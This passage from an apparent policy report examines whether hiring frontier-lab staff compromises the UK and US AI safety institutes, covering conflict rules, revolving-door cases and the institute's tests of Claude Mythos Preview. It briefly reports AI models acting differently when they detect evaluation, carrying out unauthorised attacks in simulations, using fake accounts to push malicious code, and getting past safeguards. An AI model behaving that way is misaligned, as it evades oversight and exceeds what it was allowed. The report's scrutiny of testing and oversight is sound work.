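*How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?* (Wei, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) draws on 17 interviews with experts about how the AI industry influences American policy. The revolving door was not their main concern. The interviews took place in January and February 2024 and lasted 40 to 60 minutes each. Two were with a current and a former congressional staffer, five with academics and other researchers, and ten with people at think tanks, advocacy groups and a foundation. Four of those ten were with European organisations. The researchers did not contact anyone then working for a company that develops general-purpose models.

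One researcher conducted all the interviews, and showed each interviewee a table of possible mechanisms of influence, invited them to add others, and asked which ones mattered most in AI policy. Two colleagues then sorted the answers independently. The table below lists the four mechanisms that came up most often, plus status, because it bears on shared assumptions.

| Mechanism | How it works | Interviews |
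|---|---|---|
| Agenda-setting | Companies steer discussion towards some problems and away from others | 15 of 17 |
| Advocacy | Companies lobby policymakers and meet them privately | 13 |
| Academic capture | Companies direct research agendas or promote particular researchers | 10 |
| Information management | Companies release helpful information and hold back the rest | 9 |
| Status | Policymakers defer to technical experts and admired executives | 7 |

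The experts disagreed about the revolving door, which ranked below the top four. Some said it was not yet a major issue, while others expected it to become one when the United States had binding AI rules, because companies would then pay well to hire the people who had written them. One described a situation much like the independence paradox, comparing AI to nuclear energy in the 1950s, when few credible experts were both independent of the industry and unlikely to seek a job in it after leaving government.

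These numbers show how many interviews raised a mechanism, not how strong its effect is. The experts' examples of the revolving door were mostly people who had left government to lobby for companies, such as a senior Senate aide who went to Microsoft. The interviews also took place when the American institute was just getting its first leaders. So the low ranking is weak evidence that company recruits are harmless at a testing body.

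Wei and colleagues also count a policy as capture only if it harms the public interest and industry influence caused it. Most of their interviewees did not think American AI policy met that definition at the time. By the same standard, hiring someone from OpenAI is not capture, and neither is a poor test caused by too little time with the model.

### Conflict rules in the United States and Britain

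Defenders of hiring from companies reply that governments have long managed such ties through divestment, recusal and cooling-off periods. American law is stricter about officials owning shares, but in both countries former officials can usually take a job with a company straight away.

US federal officials commit a crime if they take a substantial part in a specific matter that affects their own financial interests or those of a spouse or young child. The same statute covers the interests of a company with which the official is negotiating a job, so it applies to part of the second channel as well as the first. Its exemption for small holdings applies to publicly traded shares, so it does not help someone with equity in a private developer. An official with a conflict can stand aside or sell. Those who have to sell can get a certificate that lets them postpone capital gains tax if they put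 the money into government bonds or diversified funds.

Under a separate American rule, officials should normally stay out of specific matters involving a former employer for a year after leaving it if a reasonable person would doubt their impartiality. Their agency can give them permission to take part. The period is two years for officials who received an unusual payment of more than $10,000 when moving into government.

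American law restricts former officials' contact with the government more than their choice of employer. They may never represent a company before the government on a specific matter that they worked on personally and substantially. Senior officials also may not lobby their old agency for a year after leaving. Former officials can still advise a company behind the scenes, so these laws did not stop Kelly from joining Anthropic.

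Britain relies more on the judgement of departments. Civil servants must declare shares that their work could benefit, and then follow instructions to keep, sell or manage them. When they leave, the Business Appointment Rules may require them to apply for approval of a new job. The government can impose a waiting period, a ban on lobbying or limits on the role. These conditions rest on employment terms and, for ministers, on the Ministerial Code. Breaking them is not in itself a crime.

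In October 2025 the British government closed the Advisory Committee on Business Appointments (ACOBA), which had advised on the most senior moves. Ministers' applications went to the Independent Adviser on Ministerial Standards, and those of top officials and special advisers went to the Civil Service Commission. The government also said that ministers who seriously broke the rules could have to repay their severance money. The Commission's *Advisory Board Member UKAI Trade Organisation Limited* describes a case under the new arrangement. A former government chief digital officer could join the board of an AI trade body, but for two years after leaving office he could not advise it on policies he had played a material part in developing.

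Departments still make their own decisions about most officials below the top ranks, including most of the people who run tests at the UK institute. The reform therefore did little about the case that concerns critics of the institute's staffing.

Recusal is a particular problem for a small testing body. A recruit from Google DeepMind who stays away from Google's models for a year cannot use their most valuable knowledge where it would help most, and can still test the models of Google's rivals. The US center similarly lost Paul Christiano's expertise in model evaluations when he recused himself from all of them.

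Neither country's rules were written for a field this small. Wei and colleagues say that government ethics offices often do not understand what different jobs at an AI company involve, and that their staff need training. *Frontier AI Auditing* proposes public registers of conflicts and cooling-off periods for people who move between auditors and the companies they audit. A public register would be a cheap first step for the institutes, since outsiders currently have to trust that someone is checking for conflicts.

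### Daisy McGregor's move to Anthropic

Daisy McGregor was deputy director for international AI policy at Britain's science department, DSIT. She left on 28 February 2025 and joined Anthropic's external affairs team in London 18 days later. According to the record DSIT published, she could have no contact with the British government for three months after leaving. For a year she could not lobby it for policies that would benefit Anthropic in particular, or to win business or funding for the company.

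The exceptions were broad. Apart from the three months without contact, she could build relationships with government, share Anthropic's research, and work on anything where the two sides' interests were "aligned". She could also work on every aspect of a memorandum that Britain and Anthropic had signed that February, her last month as an official. According to ACOBA's *Advice Letter Rishi Sunak Senior Advisor Anthropic PBC* (2025), the memorandum covers joint work with the AI Security Institute on evaluating models and security risks. So by June 2025, a former official could deal with the government on Anthropic's behalf over an agreement involving the institute that tests the company's models.

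Other British moves to Anthropic had different terms. *Advice Letter Liam Booth-Smith External Affairs Anthropic PBC* also warned that Booth-Smith might exploit private-sector contacts he had gained only through his job in Downing Street.

| Person | Last government job | Time before joining Anthropic | Ban on lobbying government, from last day in office |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rishi Sunak | Prime minister | About 14 months | Two years |
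| Liam Booth-Smith | Downing Street chief of staff | Not known | Two years |
| Daisy McGregor | Deputy director, international AI policy | 18 days | One year, with exceptions |
| James Lowe | Head of AI engineering | One day | None listed |

Each lobbying ban started when the person left office, so the bans on the more senior people were less strict than they look. Sunak had about ten months of his left when ACOBA gave its advice, while McGregor had more than eleven when she started at Anthropic. But Sunak's role was narrower. He could advise only on strategy, economics and geopolitics, and could not initiate contact with the government on the company's behalf. Lowe, who joined Anthropic's technical staff, had to protect privileged information and, before he left, stay out of commercial discussions involving the company, but he faced no separate lobbying ban.

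It is hard to say how common such moves are. DSIT's lists for 2025 and for the first three months of this year (DSIT, 2026) contain ten people, two of whom, McGregor and Lowe, went to a frontier developer. None of the ten job titles mentions the AI Security Institute. But departments normally publish only senior moves, so an ordinary institute researcher could have joined a developer without being listed.

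McGregor worked on policy, not on the institute's technical staff. Her case doesn't show whether anyone softened a test, and there is no suggestion that she did anything improper. But it shows that the British government considered it acceptable for someone who had worked on AI policy to start the job after less than three weeks and talk to former colleagues after three months.

### Matt Clifford's two jobs

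Matt Clifford intended to work for Anthropic while continuing to chair the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), which spends public money on high-risk research. He had chaired ARIA since 2022 and had also written the government's AI Opportunities Action Plan. His appointment as Anthropic's managing director of international affairs, responsible for relations with governments outside North America, became public on 2 September 2026.

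Officials had known about the conflict since 31 July. The science minister told Chi Onwurah, chair of the Commons science committee, in a letter that they had assessed whether safeguards could deal with it and had agreed some in August (McDonald, 2026). Clifford was to stand aside from decisions that could benefit Anthropic, and ARIA was to make sure he could not use its information to help the company. The department's interim permanent secretary, its top official, approved the plan.

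In her letter to ministers on 4 September, published by the House of Commons, Onwurah called Clifford's dual role at ARIA and Anthropic a "clear conflict of interest". Two days later Clifford decided to resign. He wrote that he did not want the Anthropic job to distract from ARIA's work, according to Times Higher Education's *Matt Clifford resigns as Aria chair over Anthropic role*. The Guardian said that pressure from senior MPs had forced him out. Stan (2026), in *Matt Clifford quits ARIA*, thought the facts fitted both versions and found it more interesting that a government department had already cleared the arrangement.

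The terms for his last two months were stricter. ARIA could not agree any partnership with Anthropic while he remained, and had to report to the department every fortnight on how it was using the safeguards. Those terms suggest officials thought the August plan was too weak once they had to defend it in public. Onwurah had also asked whether some conflicts are too serious for recusal. McDonald did not answer directly, but said he had asked officials to look at strengthening the process.

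Some of the anger at Clifford had little to do with safety. Darling (2026), in *Matt Clifford joining Anthropic makes a joke of the UK's Sovereign AI*, complained that British start-ups would now have to compete against a superbly connected lobbyist who was supposed to champion them against American companies. ARIA funds research and does not test frontier models for the government, so the affair is not evidence about the UK institute's results. It is better evidence on the counterargument that rules can manage these ties. Officials followed the procedure the rules gave them, and their conclusion lasted less than a week after it became public. An institute researcher with a similar conflict would probably attract far less attention from MPs.

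### Shared assumptions

Even if an official has sold all their shares, has promised never to work for a developer again, and stands aside from every test of a former employer's models, critics would still object that years at a company shape a person's sense of what is normal. At a frontier developer, it is normal for next year's model to be more capable than this year's. The company's safety staff ask which tests the new model should pass and which safeguards it needs. They may be very good at answering those questions but are rarely asked whether anyone should build the model.

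An official who brings that outlook into government could run honest, difficult tests and still give ministers a narrow set of options. The report might, for instance, recommend stronger safeguards before release without considering a limit on training the next model. The people writing the advice would have left that option out because it seemed unrealistic to them, not because they wanted to hide it.

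People who have done safety work at a company can come to see building a better model as part of the solution, because that work often improves the product too. A former official at the American institute told Lawfare that reinforcement learning from human feedback, which Christiano helped invent, makes models both safer and more capable.

Wei and colleagues use the term "cultural capture" for the general process by which officials adopt an industry's views because they identify with its people, know them socially or admire them. The evidence from their interviews is mixed. Seven interviewees mentioned the influence of status, but none suggested that regulators already identified with the AI industry. It would be worth asking again whether staff at the institutes do, since most of the policymakers the interviewees discussed in early 2024 had never worked at an AI company.

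Agenda-setting, the mechanism that came up most often in the study, supports a similar conclusion for different reasons. *Brainrot* (2026) argues that corporate initiatives and technical research have shaped which AI risks get priority, and that policymakers have therefore neglected harms such as addiction and the loss of skills. A former company researcher might well share those priorities, but a professor who has read the same papers might too.

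Company research influences people well beyond company staff. *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (2025) found that companies publish fewer papers on generative AI than universities do but have an outsized influence, and that their dominance is even greater in safety and reliability, judged by total citations. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025) adds that readers cannot always tell who has an interest, citing an article on AI policy that did not disclose the industry affiliations of five of its seventeen authors. Disclosure would fix that problem but would not change which questions the field considers important. An institute that hired only academics would still inherit many of the same assumptions.

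It is also hard to tell a recruit's assumptions from the institute's instructions. Given what the two institutes are for, even a lifelong civil servant at either one would work on how to test systems that companies had already decided to build. The UK institute (AISI) describes itself on its website as designed "like a startup in the government", so some of its resemblance to a company is deliberate.

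One could try to test whether company ties weaken officials' judgement by comparing advice from colleagues who do the same job, some hired from frontier developers and some from elsewhere. If those from developers were less likely to suggest delaying or forbidding a system, that would support the critics. Nobody has published such a comparison, and the advice is mostly confidential. The result is hard to predict, since some people leave developers because they no longer assume that AI development should continue.

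Conflict rules can do little here, because an official can sell shares but cannot declare options that never occurred to them. Wei and colleagues suggest giving people from outside industry early access to policy discussions, and using advisory boards or public advocates to challenge official thinking. For the institutes, that could mean asking an outsider to review, before a test begins, which questions it leaves out. The outsider would still need to understand the test well enough to argue with the people running it, and many people with that knowledge learned the subject at a frontier developer.

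## The argument that company experience lets officials check company claims

Supporters of these hires reply that a government with no experts of its own already depends on the companies, because it has to believe what they say about their models. Officials who have worked on such models can design their own tests, notice when a company's evidence is weak, and publish different findings. If they are right, hiring from frontier developers made the UK institute more independent than hiring generalists could have.

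The UK institute's published work supports much of this. Its staff have tested models before release, published figures that outsiders could check, and reported unwelcome results about named products. It is less clear that company experience in particular made this work possible. Outsiders also know little about what the institute tells companies in private.

### What officials would otherwise have to take on trust

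When Ian Hogarth arrived in June 2023 to chair the taskforce that became the UK institute, the science department had about 1,500 civil servants. Only one was a frontier AI researcher, with three years' experience, according to the taskforce's first progress report (Frontier AI Taskforce, 2023). Hogarth wrote in the report that a neutral third party had to develop tests of AI systems, or companies would be "marking their own homework". In November, DSIT's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023) made a similar case, that most tests of the most advanced systems took place inside the companies that built them and nobody outside could verify the results.

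A company can publish a lot about a model and still leave officials with claims they cannot check. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview, a model with strong hacking skills, runs to more than 200 pages and describes several embarrassing incidents. In one test, the model had to write working attacks on an old version of the Firefox browser. It did far better than earlier models, but nearly every success relied on the same two flaws. Anthropic removed those flaws and ran the test again, and the new model still came out ahead. A less careful company might have published only the first result, and an official who had never run such a test would probably not have known to ask for a retest without the two flaws.

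Another of Anthropic's claims is harder to check. Its models had started to improve faster, which could have meant that AI was already speeding up the company's research. Anthropic interviewed the people involved and concluded that the advances it could identify came from human researchers. It admitted that it could not back this up publicly because the details were sensitive, but said it had told outside reviewers more. An official who has trained large models would know which experiments to ask about, whereas one without that experience could do little to test Anthropic's conclusion.

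Hogarth measured progress in building this expertise by adding up the research team's years of experience in frontier AI. The total rose from three years in June 2023 to 50 after eleven weeks, and then to 150, according to *Frontier AI Taskforce*. By January 2024 it was 168, and Hogarth (2024), in *AI Safety Institute*, called it the institute's core performance measure.

This is a reasonable way to measure skill, but it doesn't measure independence. It also gives managers a reason to hire people with long careers in AI, many of whom will have spent those careers at the companies being tested. The early recruits had worked at nonprofits and a university research centre as well as at DeepMind and Microsoft, so the total doesn't show how much of the expertise came from companies.

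### Why Hogarth, Leung and Irving joined

Jade Leung, who took a big pay cut to leave OpenAI, told TIME in 2024 that she left because she wanted "a public interest body" to make decisions about how AI is governed, and that "by definition" someone outside the developers had to make them. This is a good argument for having a public institute, but it helps less in deciding who should work there, since a public body could still reach the same decisions as a company if their staff thought alike.

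Hogarth told the New York Times, in the article that The Star reprinted, that he believed in "getting the technology right" and that government had a role in this. His 2024 report praised the "remarkable people" who had left industry to join the institute, and quoted praise for the institute from Demis Hassabis and Sam Altman, who run Google DeepMind and OpenAI. Inspectors don't usually publicize praise from the firms they inspect, but the institute had only just begun testing unreleased models and needed the companies to cooperate.

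Geoffrey Irving has explained his decision most fully, in the October 2024 essay *Why I joined AISI*. He wrote that safety research was moving too slowly compared with AI itself. He thought most people at AI companies meant well, but that market forces constantly pushed them to put speed before caution. He thought governments could help companies coordinate on safer choices if they understood the risks. He had also felt uneasy about doing safety research at a company, because it could speed up AI as well as make it safer.

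By the time he left the institute in 2026, Irving had become more critical of how company safety teams think. In *Reflections on AISI* he recalls that when he left DeepMind, he believed most of the safety research he cared about fitted better inside a developer. He now calls this "a bad take" and blames it partly on his "AI lab blinders". He accepts that some research needs a company's computing power or full access to its models. But he thinks this advantage, together with cultural preferences and some groupthink, limits company safety teams to a narrow set of strategies that may not be enough.

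Critics can fairly use this as evidence that a senior recruit brought a company's assumptions into government without noticing. Supporters can answer that he gave them up while working there, and that someone who had never worked at a developer might not have recognised the groupthink. The belief he gave up was about where research should happen, and he does not suggest that it made him lenient towards any model.

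All three had reasons to describe their choice favourably, and Irving encourages readers of both his essays to apply for jobs at the institute. How the institute handled a particular model is better evidence than what its leaders have said about their motives.

### The tests of Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic announced Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026. It decided against a general release, mainly because of the model's hacking ability, and offered the model to selected organisations for securing important software. Anthropic had given outside testers, including government organisations, access before the announcement. According to The Star, the UK institute was the only government body outside the United States with access for safety testing. The institute published its findings six days after the announcement.

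AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* describes two kinds of test. The first is a set of puzzles in which the model had to find a weakness in a small system and use it to retrieve hidden text. No model could solve the expert-level puzzles before April 2025, and Mythos Preview solved them 73% of the time. But each puzzle tests a specific skill in isolation, while a real attack requires dozens of connected steps.

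The institute therefore also tested models on two simulated networks. On the corporate network, Mythos Preview was the first model to finish the 32-step attack, succeeding in three of ten attempts and completing 22 steps on average. The next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, also from Anthropic, averaged 16. Mythos Preview did not complete the attack on the other network, which simulated an industrial site. It got stuck in the ordinary office computing part, so the institute did not conclude that it was bad at attacking industrial equipment.

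The testers also explained how their results could understate or overstate the model's abilities. They let the model process up to 100 million tokens (small chunks of text) per attempt, and its performance was still improving at that limit, so an attacker with more money might get further. But the networks had no active defenders, and the model was not penalized for setting off alarms. The institute said it could not be sure that Mythos Preview could attack a well-defended system.

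The table compares these results with what Anthropic published. It includes the second round of tests, which AISI reported in *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* in May.

| Task | Anthropic's account, 7 April | UK institute's results |
|---|---|---|
| Solve isolated hacking puzzles | Solved all 35 from a public set, in every trial | Solved 73% of attempts at expert level |
| Take over a simulated corporate network | An unnamed outside tester saw it succeed | 3 of 10 attempts in April; 6 of 10 in May with a newer version |
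| Attack a simulated industrial site | An unnamed outside tester saw it fail | No success in April; 3 of 10 attempts in May with a newer version |
| Find unknown flaws in real software | Found them with little human help, including in major operating systems and browsers | Left for future work |

The two accounts broadly agree. Anthropic called the model a "step-change" in finding and exploiting flaws, while the institute called it a "step up" in a field already improving quickly. The institute could also run the same tests on different companies' models. In May, for example, it reported that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had finished the corporate network attack in three of ten attempts. But the institute's published tests neither confirmed nor contradicted Anthropic's most alarming claim, which was about finding unknown flaws in real software.

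The outside tester in Anthropic's document may well have been the institute. Anthropic describes a corporate network attack that would take an expert over ten hours, and an industrial simulation that the model could not complete. If the institute was the tester, the company published a summary of the government's findings six days before the government did.

The institute's results also depend on which version of the model it tests. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) distinguishes an early internal version from a much stronger one that Anthropic gave its partners on 7 April. The institute's first results came from an older version than the one it tested in May, so they very probably understated the capabilities of the model the partners already had. More expertise would not have fixed this, because the institute can only test the version it receives.

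Epoch AI, a research group, also used the institute's figures to check Anthropic's claims. It combined about fifteen sets of tests, including the institute's puzzles and simulated networks, and estimated that Mythos Preview was seven months ahead of the trend in exploiting known flaws, with a wide 90% confidence interval of three to 13 months. Epoch AI found less evidence of a leap in discovering flaws, because Anthropic's programme had also paid for much more searching. When the model examined curl, which is heavily audited software, it found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms.

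This is probably the best public example in support of the expertise argument. A government body tested a model that most people could not use, and the test figures helped outsiders tell the stronger part of a company's claim from the weaker part.

It is less clear how much of the credit belongs to people from frontier developers, because the institute has not said who ran the tests. Building a realistic network to attack requires hacking experience, which a recruit from GCHQ or a security firm could supply. Former company researchers are more likely to know how to get the best performance out of a model. That skill matters because a test that gives the model too few tokens or poor tools will make it look safer than it is. So the case supports having experts in government more strongly than it supports hiring them from developers.

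### Gaps in safeguards and other unwelcome findings

The institute has been finding weak safeguards for most of its existence. AISI's *Fourth progress report* (2024) said that even basic attempts could bypass the safeguards in the models tested. By December 2025 the institute had evaluated over 30 models, according to techUK's *UK AI Security Institute releases inaugural Frontier AI Trends Report* (2025). The UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* said that safeguards were improving by then, but that every system tested was still vulnerable. In May 2026 The Star reported that the institute had found major safety gaps in every leading model it had tested, including Anthropic's Claude and Google's Gemini.

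No leading model passed. This counts against the critics, because one might expect at least one to have passed if former employees were going easy on the companies they came from. But a result that applies to every company embarrasses no particular one, so it is easier to publish than a finding that Google's safeguards are worse than OpenAI's.

According to The Star, Xander Davies, the head of the red team, is 25 and chose the institute over a technology job in San Francisco after attending Harvard. That suggests he did not learn to break models through a long career at a developer, which complicates the expertise argument. Irving, who had worked at two developers, advised his team. Having a few company veterans advise talented people from elsewhere may therefore work, and it would reduce the number of staff with company ties.

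The institute has also published unwelcome findings about named products. In September 2026 AISI reported that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra carried out unauthorised attacks in simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models. It published this even though Leung had worked at OpenAI. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reported that in October the institute and Anthropic disagreed in public about why newer models had behaved better than Claude Mythos 5. The two explanations were better training and that the models had detected that they were being evaluated. The disagreement suggests that the institute was not simply repeating what the company told it.

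Several titles and summaries on AISI's blog up to late October 2026 name models from Anthropic and OpenAI, but none names a model from Google, Meta or xAI. Loyalty to a former employer is a poor explanation for Google's absence. The institute has recruited two senior researchers from Google DeepMind, but no leader of the institute is known to have come from Meta or xAI. The posts themselves may also discuss models that their summaries leave out.

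### Findings that outsiders cannot judge

Officials who are good at testing a company's model may still be unwilling to criticise the company. A red team could criticise a model harshly in private while its institute published only mild conclusions. DSIT's founding paper allowed for this, since it said the institute would share test results "as appropriate". It also said the institute would not declare any system safe.

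In *Reflections on AISI*, Irving gives two visible examples of the institute's influence. In his first days there, he helped to get the technical details right in the Seoul Commitments, safety promises that companies made at a summit in 2024. More recently, the British and other governments took up the Mythos results. He writes that much more happens behind the scenes, "I assure you it is happening", but gives no example. He may well be right, but readers have to take his word for it, and the institute exists partly so that ministers don't have to rely on such assurances from companies.

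Some secrecy is justified, because criminals could use a published method for defeating safeguards. But the institute could leave out the method and still publish how serious each fault was, how long the company took to fix it, and whether the fix worked. If it did this for every company, outsiders could see whether it was treating some more gently than others.

Testers may also be tactful because they want access to the next model. In September, Anthropic reportedly withheld Mythos 5.1 from the institute before release, the first time it had done so (Kelly 2026, *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*). The following month, a minister said that access would continue (Stan 2026, *UK to keep testing OpenAI and Anthropic models before release*).

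### Whether people who leave are less loyal

Supporters of the hires also argue that people who leave an AI company for a public job are probably less attached to the company than its average employee, so it would be a mistake to assume that they think like the colleagues who stayed. These recruits give up the rapidly rising pay, prestige and chance to learn from leading colleagues that companies offered. The taskforce's leaders found that persuading top researchers to join government was their hardest task, according to Computer Weekly's *Frontier AI Taskforce starts recruitment drive*.

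Some people who leave AI companies are critical of them. A former colleague told Fortune (2024) that by August 2024 about half of the roughly 30 OpenAI staff working on the safety of artificial general intelligence (AI that could match people at most tasks) had left. Jan Leike, who had helped lead one of the safety teams, said on resigning that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". But Leike stayed in the industry by joining Anthropic, and a recruit who is angry with OpenAI might be too kind to its rivals.

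A pay cut is weaker evidence of independence when it lasts only for a two-year "tour of duty", or when the person taking it has already made a lot of money. The argument works better for people who have left a company for good than for employees on loan, who have the same skills but still have a job to go back to. In 2023, DSIT also considered using employees on loan.

The institute could test the selection argument with its own staff. Former company employees and other testers could grade how serious the same failures by several companies' models are, with the makers' names hidden, and then grade a similar set with the names shown. If seeing their old company's name made former employees more lenient than their colleagues, that would suggest loyalty, while harsher grades would suggest a grudge. The institute could also publish how many technical staff go back to frontier developers and how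 soon. A survey of company employees, repeated after some of them had joined government, would show whether the critical ones are more likely to move.

No such results are public, so the selection argument is plausible but untested. Even if it is right, people who leave AI companies because they think AI is advancing too fast may be independent of those companies but still biased. Irving joined the institute partly because of that worry.

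## The argument that these staff bring too much alarm about loss of control

Many safety researchers share Irving's worry about the speed of AI, and some critics think this worry distorts official judgement more than any tie to a company does. They argue that researchers from frontier developers bring into government a belief in extreme risks that most officials and many academics doubt. In their view, advice to ministers then overstates the risk of losing control of AI and gives too little attention to the harms AI already causes.

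This bias could affect an institute's work even if nobody misreports a result. Staff time is limited, so a team that spends six months testing whether models can copy themselves can't spend those months studying how AI is used for fraud. And when a model ignores an instruction, staff who expect a catastrophe may see an early sign of it where a colleague would see an ordinary bug.

The people who make this argument agree on little else. Campaigners say alarm about loss of control protects the big AI companies from regulation of what they do now. David Sacks, an investor who became President Trump's AI adviser, says such alarm leads to too much regulation. Some scientists reportedly worried about the objectivity of a government laboratory.

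### British criticism in 2023 and 2024

The Citizens, the nonprofit that questioned the British taskforce's links to Google in 2023, also objected to the beliefs of some taskforce members. It described several as adherents of effective altruism, a movement that ranks causes by how much good they can be expected to do. Many effective altruists rank preventing an AI catastrophe near the top. In The Citizens' view, this focus helped technology companies by drawing attention away from biased algorithms and disinformation and toward a "far-off apocalypse".

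Byline Times' main examples were two researchers. Paul Christiano, who later joined the American institute, was working at OpenAI and advising Open Philanthropy, a funder linked to the movement, when Open Philanthropy gave OpenAI $30 million in 2017. David Krueger, an academic, had received five grants totalling $2.34 million from similar funders. Byline Times wrote that he had "personally received" about that much, but neither account gives the purpose of the grants, and a grant to an academic usually pays for a research group. The science department did not answer Byline Times' questions about Christiano's finances or its own conflict-of-interest rules.

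The critics' best evidence that other problems were getting less attention came from elsewhere in government. In September 2023 The Record's *British government quietly sacks entire board of independent AI advisers* reported that the government had disbanded an eight-member board once expected to hold public bodies to account for their use of algorithms. One former member said that existential risk (a threat to humanity's survival) seemed to be the focus, "at least in the PM's office", according to The Next Web (2023). That remark suggests what the prime minister's priorities were, but it does not show that safety researchers on the taskforce wanted the board to go.

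Other campaigners have made the point without accusing individuals. The AI Now Institute argues that existential fears often "eclipsed" the material harms of corporate control over AI and distracted from enforcing existing laws. AlgorithmWatch takes long-term risks seriously but thinks superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, gets "outsized attention" when existing models urgently need governance.

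The House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee supported a version of this argument in its February 2024 report, *Large language models and generative AI*. The peers thought the government had become too focused on a narrow view of AI safety, according to SCL's *House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee publishes report about LLMs* (2024). They considered apocalyptic fears exaggerated and were more concerned about cyber-attacks, child abuse material, terrorist content and disinformation. But they did not rule out catastrophe, and they wanted mandatory safety tests for high-risk models, as Decision Marketing's *Govt’s AI apocalypse fears ‘put UK tech goldrush at risk’* reported. They also asked for protection against "inadvertent regulatory capture and groupthink" in the science department, according to International Business Times UK's *House of Lords Report Urges UK Government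 to Reevaluate AI Safety Focus*.

The House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee's *Corrected oral evidence* (2023) records this disagreement at the inquiry's first hearing. Ian Hogarth, the taskforce's chair, said that if he had to choose, he would call AI "underhyped". He said the computing power behind a given model had grown 100-million-fold in a decade, and that exponential growth always takes people by surprise. Neil Lawrence, a machine learning professor at Cambridge, described language models as simulations of human thought built from human data, and was more worried about who would control them.

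The argument about company recruits does not fit Hogarth and Lawrence very well, since Hogarth was an investor and Lawrence holds a professorship named after DeepMind. The UK institute's hacking tests have since shown that Hogarth was right about capabilities, but they do not show that he is right about how likely people are to lose control of AI systems.

The taskforce's stated plans were also less apocalyptic than its critics suggested. In its first progress report, the Frontier AI Taskforce gave cybersecurity and biosecurity as its examples of growing risk. Hogarth had published an essay on the dangers of superintelligence, but according to TIME's *Ian Hogarth*, he said the taskforce would prioritise research into near-term risks. The critics have a stronger case on harms such as biased algorithms, which were not among those examples. But ministers set the scope there too, as the institute's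 later change of name showed.

### The dispute over Paul Christiano

The best-known American dispute began before Christiano started at NIST. In March 2024 VentureBeat reported that NIST staff and scientists had threatened to resign over his expected appointment. They reportedly feared that his association with effective altruism and longtermism, which gives priority to humanity's long-term future, could compromise the institute's objectivity. The choice reportedly came directly from Gina Raimondo, the commerce secretary, and one of the article's sources alleged that the hiring process was rushed.

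The evidence of a revolt is weak. VentureBeat relied on at least two anonymous sources with "direct knowledge of the situation" and did not say whether they worked at NIST. It asked Raimondo, Christiano and Elizabeth Kelly, the institute's director, for comment, but the article includes no reply. After Raimondo announced the appointment in April, Ars Technica looked for public signs that NIST staff might leave and found none. It also noted that the Commerce Department does not comment on staffing, so the threats remain neither confirmed nor denied.

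Christiano's views were unusual for a government scientist. On a podcast in 2023 he spoke of a "50/50 chance" of doom, according to SiliconANGLE (2024). A NIST scientist with no opinion of effective altruism could still object to this, because the agency's reputation rests on careful measurement and nobody can measure the probability of doom.

Divyansh Kaushik of the Federation of American Scientists told VentureBeat that he understood why scientists would be apprehensive about a programme to evaluate "hypothetical risks". But he also called Christiano "extremely qualified" for tasks that President Biden's executive order had given the institute, such as work on chemical, biological and nuclear risks.

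Testers can do those tasks without having a view about doom. A well-designed test of whether a model can help someone make a nerve agent should produce the same result whether the tester puts the chance of doom at 50% or 0.5%. The tester's view matters more in choosing which tests to run and in telling officials how worried to be about the results.

The reported objection was also to Christiano's beliefs, not his years at OpenAI. It would apply equally to an academic such as Krueger, so a ban on hiring from frontier developers would not have addressed it. The Daily Beast's *The AI Doomers Have Infiltrated Washington* went further, describing "new age ideologues" who believe that AI will become conscious and wipe out humanity. But a system could escape its operators' control without being conscious.

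### David Sacks's accusation against Anthropic

In October 2025 Sacks accused Anthropic of "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering", as Pietsch (2025) reported in *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering*. He also said the company was mainly responsible for a "state regulatory frenzy" that was damaging start-ups.

Sacks was responding to an essay by Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic. 404 Media quoted dramatic passages in which Clark called AI "a real and mysterious creature", but he also urged readers to master their fears. He wanted AI companies to be open about what they build and to listen to people's concerns.

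The economics behind the accusation are plausible. Some costs of complying with safety rules, such as hiring lawyers and running tests, are harder for a small company to bear than a large one, so a large developer could gain from rules that its smaller rivals can't afford to follow. But a developer that sincerely thought AI was dangerous would support many of the same rules, so support for regulation doesn't show which motive a developer has.

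Anthropic rejected the accusation. Clark called it "perplexing" and said the company was "extremely lined up" with the administration in many areas (The Decoder, *Trump's AI advisor accuses Anthropic of "regulatory capture"*). Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said in a statement that the company shared the administration's aim of maintaining America's lead in AI (Washington Examiner, *Anthropic brings on policy heavyweight from Trump’s first term*, 2026). The investor Reid Hoffman also defended the company (Nolan, *Reid Hoffman rallies behind Anthropic in clash with Trump administration*, 2025).

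Sacks was criticising a company's lobbying, so his charge counts against hiring its former staff only if they carry the company's message into government, intentionally or not. The White House quickly removed Collin Burns from the US center, which suggests that some White House officials distrust people from Anthropic as well as its lobbyists.

### How worried people inside the companies are

In September 2026 Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic with a public warning that AI companies were "gambling with our lives". He had spent three years researching how to train models, mostly at OpenAI. He wrote that people building AI "earnestly believe" it could kill everyone by the end of the decade.

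Two senior researchers still at Anthropic supported parts of his account, as Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”*. Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's alignment science work, put the chance that AI kills all humans within the next decade above 10%, and said the company does not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence. Samuel Marks, who leads another safety team, wrote in a personal capacity that "the more senior the employee, the more concerned they are".

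Coxon's warning is difficult to explain as marketing. He told Axios that he had left after four months, two months before any of his Anthropic shares would have vested. He still has shares in OpenAI, but he criticised OpenAI too. Hubinger and Marks may well own Anthropic shares, but "we have no plan yet" is poor promotion for a company preparing to sell shares to the public.

Worried insiders also disagree about what to do. Coxon said that Anthropic's staff understand the risks but feel they must get to powerful AI first because they trust their rivals less. He thought there was sometimes "excessive paranoia" about OpenAI and China, which helped justify pressing ahead. So of two people from the same company who both fear extinction, one could advise a government to slow AI down and the other to help the most careful developer win.

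The table shows how much views differ by person and by job. It also draws on The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Anthropic worker quits over AI firms ‘gambling with our lives’*.

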